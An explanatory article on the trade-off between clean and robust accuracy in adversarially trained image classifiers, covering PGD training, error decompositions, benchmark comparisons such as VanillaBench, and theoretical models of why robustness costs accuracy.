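# The trade-off between standard error and robust error in adversarially trained models, and how to compare defences fairly

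## Standard error, robust error and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to keep giving the right label when someone has deliberately altered the input by a small amount. The resulting models resist such changes far better than ordinary ones, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and they disagree about how large it is, where it comes from and how much of it better training can remove. The disagreement concerns two error rates, one for unaltered inputs and one for inputs under attack.

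### Adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record in the scaling used by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% (recounted in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The two pictures look identical to a person. The altered picture is an adversarial example, the alteration is a perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is an attack.

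Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·*m*·*n*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so shifting each by 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves the sum by about 96*m*. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and with weights of similar size it would typically move the sum by less than 2*m*. The attack does harm because its many tiny changes are coordinated, so testing a model on noisy images reveals little about how it behaves under attack.

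### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which specifies the attacks the model is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy tends to fail once attackers learn how it works.

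For capabilities, most of the literature sets a perturbation budget, ε, and measures the perturbation δ with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the brightness range in one value, or a little over 2/255 in all 3,072 values at once. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so robust accuracy under one does not measure robust accuracy under the other.

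Real attackers obey neither limit. They can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms as precise enough to test, and argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

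Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and, in the version that *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes, over a million training photographs. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

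### The two errors and what lies between them

Write *f*(*x*) for the label that a model gives to input *x*, and *y* for the correct label. The standard error is the chance that the model mislabels an unchanged input. The robust error is the chance that at least one perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{std}} = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big(f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big)$$

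In practice, the standard error and the robust error are both shares of a test set. Clean accuracy is 1 minus the standard error, and robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the standard error "natural error", as do many later papers.

A model's robust error is always at least as large as its standard error. Any perturbation budget ε allows δ = 0, so every image the model already misclassifies also counts towards its robust error. The two errors are equal when ε = 0. As ε grows, robust error can rise or stay level but cannot fall, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

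The same reasoning gives the identity on which much of the later work depends. Take any image that counts towards the robust error. Either the model mislabels it unchanged, or the model labels it correctly and some allowed perturbation spoils the answer. No image can be in both situations, so the shares add:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr\big(f(x) = y, \text{ but } f(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big)$$

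Zhang and colleagues call the second term the boundary error. If a model labels an image correctly but an attacker can change the prediction, the image must lie within ε of the model's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes. They state the identity for two labels, but the same argument works for any number. A model's boundary error is its clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy.

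A small boundary error does not by itself make a model good. A model that answers "cat" to every picture has a boundary error of zero, because no perturbation changes its answer, but its standard error on the ten equally sized classes of CIFAR-10 is 90%. Robust error is the sum of the two, and a training method can lower that sum while raising one of its parts.

### Training against the worst perturbation

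Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce a loss *L*, a number that is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label. The loss replaces the plain count of mistakes because a count has no useful gradient for the training procedure to follow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work has kept:

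$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum describes an attacker who, for fixed weights, looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the trainer could bring the worst-case loss close to zero everywhere, none of those perturbations could cause an error.

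Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so the usual approach approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the procedure climbs the loss. One step under an ℓ∞ budget is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. Consider one pixel value that stands at 120 in the original image, so that the attack may place it anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 127. A backward pass through the network yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. If the derivative for this one is positive, raising the value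 raises the loss, and the step takes it to 129. That is one level too far, so the projection sets it to 128. With a negative derivative the value would have gone down to 125. All 3,072 values move together in this way, and the next step starts from a fresh gradient at the new image. For an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

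Training then alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program runs several PGD steps (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and updates the weights. It then attacks the next batch using the updated model. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight backward passes instead of one, which accounts for most of the extra computation. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, partly justifies the weight update. If the loss is smooth and the perturbed images truly maximise it, a small step against the gradient at those images also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the worst-case training loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

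Mądry and colleagues examined whether PGD comes near the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and no run reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out rare high-loss points that every run missed.

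Training with a weaker attack in the inner loop can fail to make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained this way learn to recognise the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. Network size also matters. Some small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training, as the "cat" model above does.

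Adversarial training does not always increase standard error. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images. This reduced the network's standard error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version had an even lower standard error, and its error on FGSM images was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Training with random noise of the same size instead gave an error of 86.2% on FGSM images. On photographs, adversarial training has usually increased standard error.

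### The CIFAR-10 figures of 2019

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, gave what became a standard illustration of how adversarial training can raise standard error. They don't state the attack or perturbation budget used for their table, but the two clean accuracies and the higher robust accuracy match the results of Mądry and colleagues for a wide residual network attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The three errors are 100% minus the corresponding accuracies.

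| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 87.3% | −7.9 |
| Robust accuracy | 3.5% | 45.8% | +42.3 |
| Standard error | 4.8% | 12.7% | +7.9 |
| Boundary error | 91.7% | 41.5% | −50.2 |
| Robust error | 96.5% | 54.2% | −42.3 |

Adversarial training reduced boundary error (correct answers that the attack could overturn) by 50.2 points and increased standard error by 7.9 points, so robust error fell by 42.3 points. The remaining robust error of 54.2% consisted of 12.7 points of standard error and 41.5 points of boundary error. The attack overturned 96% of the ordinary model's correct answers and 48% of the adversarially trained model's. With no attacker present, the adversarially trained model made about 790 more mistakes than the ordinary model on a test set of 10,000 images.

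Both models labelled every unchanged training image correctly, and the adversarially trained model also labelled all the attacked versions correctly. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, and the loss of accuracy occurred only on images it had not seen.

These numbers are out of date as measurements of what adversarial training can do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models and reports that the one with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget. Its standard error is 6.4%, half the earlier figure, and its boundary error is 18.3%.

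### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust error is defined over every perturbation within the budget, and no test can try them all. If each of 3,072 pixel values can take 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above it, a single CIFAR image has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 allowed versions. An attack tries a few dozen or a few thousand of them. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but an attack can also fail because it missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test images, and it can only go down as attacks improve.

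Tests by Mądry and colleagues on one fixed CIFAR-10 network show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. The network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on the CIFAR-10 model from the same work and lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. One of the gradient-based attacks in the set lowered it to 44.28% by itself. Relying on the conjecture about PGD thus overstated this model's robust accuracy by about three points, but its accuracy did not collapse as that of many other defences has.

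Newer models show similar gaps. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD for what appears to be the same model that Bunzel lists at 75.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is also an upper bound. On CIFAR-100, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under a stronger attack.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label the model assigns to a given image. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs when available, but in 2019 the models that allowed them were estimated to be far less robust than the best models without proofs. For most models in use, only the upper bound is available.

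Only the boundary error in the identity is uncertain. Running the model once on each test image gives the exact standard error on the test set. The measured boundary error includes only the errors the attack finds, so the 41.5 points in the 2019 example are a minimum. A weak attack makes the boundary error look smaller without changing the standard error, which makes the trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy look better than it is.

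## Measuring how much clean accuracy robust training costs

The clean accuracy lost through robust training is measured against an undefended model, so the result depends on which one is chosen. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 example, the robust model scored 7.9 points below an ordinarily trained network and 12.1 points below the best undefended classifier published by 2019, which scored 99.37%. Both differences are correct, so readers need to know which baseline a paper used.

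Most papers on robust training make neither. They report clean accuracy and robust accuracy and compare both with earlier robust models. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison in July 2026, defining the accuracy gap of a robust model *m* as

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_m - r$$

where *a_m* is the robust model's clean accuracy and *r* is the clean accuracy of an undefended reference model. A gap of −8 points means eight more mistakes on every hundred unaltered images. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty lies in choosing *r*.

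### Which undefended model to compare with

For someone deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier, the relevant reference is the best published model, because they could deploy that instead. The accuracy gap then also includes the effect of other differences between the models, such as a newer architecture, a larger network or pretraining on hundreds of millions of extra images. The best model of the same year is a fairer reference for judging what researchers could have achieved at the time. The median published model represents an ordinary competitor, but it depends heavily on who submits results. The ImageNet leaderboard that Bunzel used has 105 entries, with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that learned from one or a few examples.

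None of these references isolates the effect of adversarial training. To isolate it, the undefended model should at least have the same architecture as the robust one.

VanillaBench compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with all four kinds of reference. Bunzel took the best, median and same-year accuracies from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results into leaderboards. The architecture baselines come from public model collections and the papers that introduced each architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, with the number of exact architecture matches in brackets.

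| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Best model | Median model | Best of same year | Same or related architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

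(Some of the paper's figure captions give ranges that contradict its tables. The numbers here follow the tables.)

Comparing models with the same architecture removes about a third of the gap in clean accuracy to the best undefended model on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and about half of it on ImageNet. The same-year column barely differs from the first column because undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.50% by 2020 and stayed there.

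Averages over all 186 models include many old ones, so the ten most robust models in each group better indicate the accuracy a user could get. Their clean accuracy is below that of the best undefended model by 5.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100 by every measure.

On CIFAR-10, the architecture-matched gap in clean accuracy is less than half as large under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞, though the two groups contain different models. Clean accuracy is also higher under ℓ2 when the method is the same. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a WideResNet-28-10, which is 28 layers deep and 10 times the basic width. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists its clean accuracy as 92.44% after training for the ℓ∞ budget and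 95.16% after training for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The difference comes from these budgets as much as from the norms, since the ℓ2 budget is the weaker threat.

The clean accuracy of robust models has improved over time. Between 2019 and 2024, the mean for ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 86.99% to 91.42%, though it peaked at 93.16% in 2023. The gap between this mean and the best undefended model of the year shrank from 12.4 points to 8.1. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 62.56% to 77.35% and the gap shrank from 25.0 points to 13.7.

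The early ImageNet figures, however, are based on very few models. The 2019 mean is the score of a single ResNet-50 on RobustBench, and the 2020 mean matches the average of four networks from the same family. Later entries mostly use newer architectures, which classify better with or without adversarial training. Some of the apparent reduction in clean accuracy lost to robust training is therefore due to general progress in image classification.

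### Problems with the matched baselines

The architecture-matched column comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it is also the least reliable. Bunzel found baselines for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of them, all on the CIFAR datasets, come from a related architecture because nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the exact one. For example, Bunzel's CIFAR-10 baseline for the WideResNet-70-16 is the 95.34% that a WideResNet-40-8 scored. This is probably too low, because the baseline for the WideResNet-28-10, a much smaller network than the 70-16, is 96.00%.

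This low baseline of 95.34% explains why some robust models seem to beat their undefended counterparts on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's text mentions only two such cases in the whole benchmark, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and by 0.39 on ImageNet, but those are just the largest leads in each group. RobustBench lists three robust WideResNet-70-16 models above the baseline under ℓ2, with clean accuracies of 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. None of them would be ahead of a 96.00% baseline.

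Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison appears to use a CIFAR-10 baseline by mistake. It places the most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a far easier task. On CIFAR-100, the undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The widest matched gap in this group, −34.48 points, fits the same mistake, since 34.48 points below 95.34% is 60.86%, the clean accuracy of another WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench. The mean gap of −17.47 points is therefore too pessimistic. The ten exact matches give a better estimate, −13.96 points, though the sample is small.

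Exact matches have a different weakness, because someone else trained the baseline differently. For the WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses the 96.00% reported in the paper that introduced it, while Croce and colleagues list an undefended network with the same architecture at 94.78%. The choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. The ℓ2 model of Wang and colleagues is 0.84 points less accurate than the first baseline but 0.38 points more accurate than the second. On ImageNet, Bunzel uses the original torchvision weights. The later weights, from an improved training recipe, are more accurate and would have widened the gaps.

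Some of the ImageNet matches labelled "exact" are only approximate. Several of the robust networks have a modified first stage, and Bunzel matched these to the nearest standard design. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench (81.48%), combines a robust network with an undefended one, so no single undefended architecture corresponds to it.

The other references also have faults. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries after the site's maintainers trimmed them, so adding or removing one can change a median. The trimming probably also explains why Bunzel's best undefended CIFAR-10 model for 2018 scores 93.57%, although the WideResNet-28-10 had reached 96.00% in 2016. The newest robust models in the benchmark date from 2024, so a paper from mid-2026 describes the field as it was about two years earlier.

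Judging from the matched figures, robust training seems to lower clean accuracy by around 8 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and on ImageNet, and by perhaps 14 points on CIFAR-100. The baseline is uncertain by a point or two, so differences of that size between individual models mean little.

### Training the same network twice

A better-controlled way to measure the loss in clean accuracy is to train one architecture twice with the same data and schedule, once on ordinary images and once on perturbed ones. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, did this on ImageNet because they needed comparable networks for a study of transfer learning. They trained every network from scratch for 90 passes through the data with the same optimiser settings, and used three steps of PGD to perturb the images for the robust versions. The table shows the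 undefended network's clean accuracy and the change, in points, at each ℓ∞ budget.

| Network | Undefended accuracy | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | −3.66 | −6.33 | −10.16 | −17.30 | −27.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | −2.07 | −3.75 | −6.70 | −11.94 | −21.27 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | −1.15 | −2.32 | −4.62 | −8.56 | −16.15 |

The loss in clean accuracy grows steadily with the perturbation budget, and at each budget it is smaller for larger networks. At 4/255, the WideResNet-50-2, with 68.9 million parameters, loses half as much as the ResNet-18, with 11.7 million. A single figure for the loss on ImageNet therefore means little without the network's size, and VanillaBench's mean of −8.52 depends on which networks people happened to submit.

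Robust training doesn't reduce clean accuracy at very small budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, the WideResNet-50-2 scored 77.17%, about 0.2 points above the same network trained without a defence. But that budget, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, shifts each value by only about a thirtieth of one brightness level, and the 0.2-point difference could also be chance variation between training runs. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the same architecture lost 10.07 points, and ShuffleNet, a compact network, lost 21.38.

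*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) extended these pairs to other datasets while studying whether robust networks resemble one another. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 79.00% without adversarial training, 79.28% after training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and 69.88% at a budget of 3. The other three architectures lost between 7.0 and 16.1 points at the largest budget. The pattern is much the same as on the full dataset.

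A matched pair can still mislead if the shared training settings suit neither model, as the CIFAR-10 results of Klabunde and colleagues show. They reused the ImageNet settings almost unchanged, and their undefended Wide ResNet-50-2 reached only 83.31%, on a dataset where ordinary networks pass 94%. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowered that by 11.3 points, about three times the mean matched gap in VanillaBench. A few entries also look like failed runs or misplaced numbers. For example, a ResNet-18 scores 81.86% at a budget of 0.25 and 90.30% at 0.5, although the larger budget should be harder.

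In a looser comparison that covers newer architectures, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) matched 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same networks. Mean accuracy was 74% for the adversarially trained models and 82% for the ordinary ones. This 8-point drop is close to VanillaBench's figure, but both studies rely on models that other people trained and published, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

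Across all 326 models in the same study, more accurate models tended to be more robust, which Hesse and colleagues count as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. But the models differ in size, training data and much else, and some of these differences improve both accuracy and robustness. In 25 other matched pairs, for example, starting from self-supervised pretraining (training without labels) raised accuracy from 81% to 84% and the share of correct answers that survived attack from 16% to 24%. The positive correlation is therefore compatible with adversarial training lowering each network's accuracy, an effect that only the matched pairs that differ in adversarial training can measure.

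Synthetic images are the largest remaining obstacle to a fair comparison between standard and robust models on the CIFAR datasets. The experiments in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) added 30 million or 100 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones. Such images raise clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports gains in clean accuracy of up to 7.5 points for ℓ∞ training and 7.8 for ℓ2.

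The effect on the measured loss of clean accuracy can be large. With better generated images, Wang and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of a robust WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 to 72.58%, from 62.41% for an earlier robust model of the same architecture. This narrows the gap to the usual undefended baseline of 80.75% from 18.3 points to 8.2, but that baseline was trained without generated images. If the same images would also improve an undefended network, the true loss is more than 8.2 points, and part of the narrowing is the benefit of more data. Measuring the true loss would require an undefended WideResNet-28-10 trained on the same mixture of real and generated images, with a schedule tuned for ordinary training. The pairs from Salman and colleagues and from Klabunde and colleagues use real images only, so they cannot be used to determine how much clean accuracy the leading CIFAR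 models lose through robust training.

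## Data on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

Robust training might reduce clean accuracy because training sets are too small or training methods are poor, in which case more data or better methods could remove the trade-off. The cause could also be the data distribution itself, if every highly accurate classifier for it is easy to attack, including the best one that could be built from unlimited data. Researchers have constructed distributions that provably have this property, but it is much harder to establish whether the distribution of photographs has it too.

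### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known construction comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has *d* + 1 numerical features. The first, *x*₁, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* is normally distributed with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

When *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that outputs *x*₁.

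Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06*y* from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which is the mean for the opposite label. The classifier that uses the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The one that uses *x*₁ is still right 95% of the time, because changing the sign of *x*₁ would take a shift of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues call *x*₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust features. Without an attack, the non-robust features together predict the label better than *x*₁ does, so ordinary training relies on them.

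Combining the two kinds of feature cleverly does not avoid the problem. Let *u* be a classifier's error rate on unchanged inputs whose *x*₁ is right, and *v* its error rate on unchanged inputs whose *x*₁ is wrong. Its standard error, for which the theorem uses the letter δ (here not a perturbation), is

$$\delta = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features and leaves *x*₁ alone. If *x*₁ was right, it now points to *y* while the weak features point to −*y*. Unchanged inputs with label −*y* and a wrong *x*₁ have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier must answer *y* equally often on both. That answer is correct for the attacked inputs and an error for the unchanged ones. The classifier is therefore right on attacked inputs with a right *x*₁ at rate *v*, and by the same argument it is right on those with a wrong *x*₁ at rate *u*. Its accuracy against this attack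 is

$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)\,v + p\,u\Big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The inequality holds because *p* is at least one half. Allowing the adversary other attacks within the budget cannot raise robust accuracy, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on robust accuracy for every classifier.

With *p* = 0.95, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier that uses only *x*₁ reaches this last limit, and switching from it to one with 99% clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

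The derivation doesn't involve a training set, so the result holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly, and more data cannot help. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with a slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear classifier in this model leads to over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal *p*.

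To see whether real data behave similarly, they trained linear classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 put none on pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The test figures in the same table can't be right as printed, because they show higher robust accuracy than clean accuracy for the adversarially trained model. The pattern fits the theory, but a linear classifier for two digits is very different from a deep network for photographs.

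Their experiments with training sets of different sizes provide more direct evidence. With few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained model became less accurate than the ordinary one. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, we would expect the opposite trend. However, even the largest training sets were finite, so the experiments cannot show what would happen with unlimited data.

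### Alternating intervals

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because noise could produce any set of weak features under either label. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict even without overlap. The input is a single number, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of width ε, so ε = 0.1 gives ten intervals.

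The best ordinary classifier outputs the label of the interval that contains the input, and its standard error is 0. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can always change the answer, and the boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its standard error and robust error are both 1/2.

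No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 on this data. Each point in a −1 interval pairs with the point ε to its right, which lies in a +1 interval. The attacker can move both points to their midpoint, where any classifier must give them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. An attacker who moves a point into the next interval has arguably also changed its correct label, so the example depends on a definition of robust error that keeps the original label.

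### An exact formula for Gaussian data

Both examples make the conflict severe. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the exact optimum for a more ordinary case, in which each class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The two classes are equally likely, with means μ and −μ. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach is

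$$R^*_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon) = Q\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(|\mu_i| - \epsilon,\, 0)^2}\right)$$

Here *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*, so a larger square root means a smaller error. |μᵢ| measures how far feature *i* separates the two classes. An attacker can shift the feature by ε towards the other class, which leaves a separation of |μᵢ| − ε, or none if ε is at least |μᵢ|. The best classifier is linear and weights each feature by its remaining separation, so it ignores more features as ε grows.

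Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, a hundred others have a mean of 0.2, and ε is 0.2. The formula and the corresponding calculation for a fixed linear classifier give these errors:

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best with no attacker, uses all 101 features | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Best against the attacker, uses one feature | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points here, even when both means are known exactly. This is a much milder form of the effect in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

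The trade-off disappears if the attacker has an ℓ2 budget instead. The lowest robust error is then *Q*(‖μ‖₂ − ε) for budgets up to ‖μ‖₂. The same classifier reaches it for every such ε, including zero, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. The attacker still causes extra errors, which means that robust error above standard error is not by itself a trade-off. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that the conflict in the ℓ∞ case comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the geometry of the data.

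The choice of model can add to the trade-off caused by the data. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, analysed how robust training affects the ordinary loss of a fixed architecture. For small budgets, and under smoothness assumptions, the best parameters move a distance proportional to ε away from the point where the ordinary loss is lowest. The loss is nearly flat there, so it rises only in proportion to ε². Halving a small budget should therefore cut the rise to a quarter. The ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues trained in pairs do not fit this prediction. For their WideResNet-50-2, halving the budget only about halved the drop in clean accuracy, throughout the range from 8/255 to 0.5/255. Those budgets may be too large for the approximation, or accuracy may behave differently from loss.

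### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image datasets are not like these constructions. If two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, an attacker with budget ε can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can be robust on both. So they searched each dataset for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value.

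| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training-set distances exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples. Every distance in the table exceeds 2ε. On CIFAR-10, ε would have to rise to about 27/255 before perturbations could make the closest pair identical.

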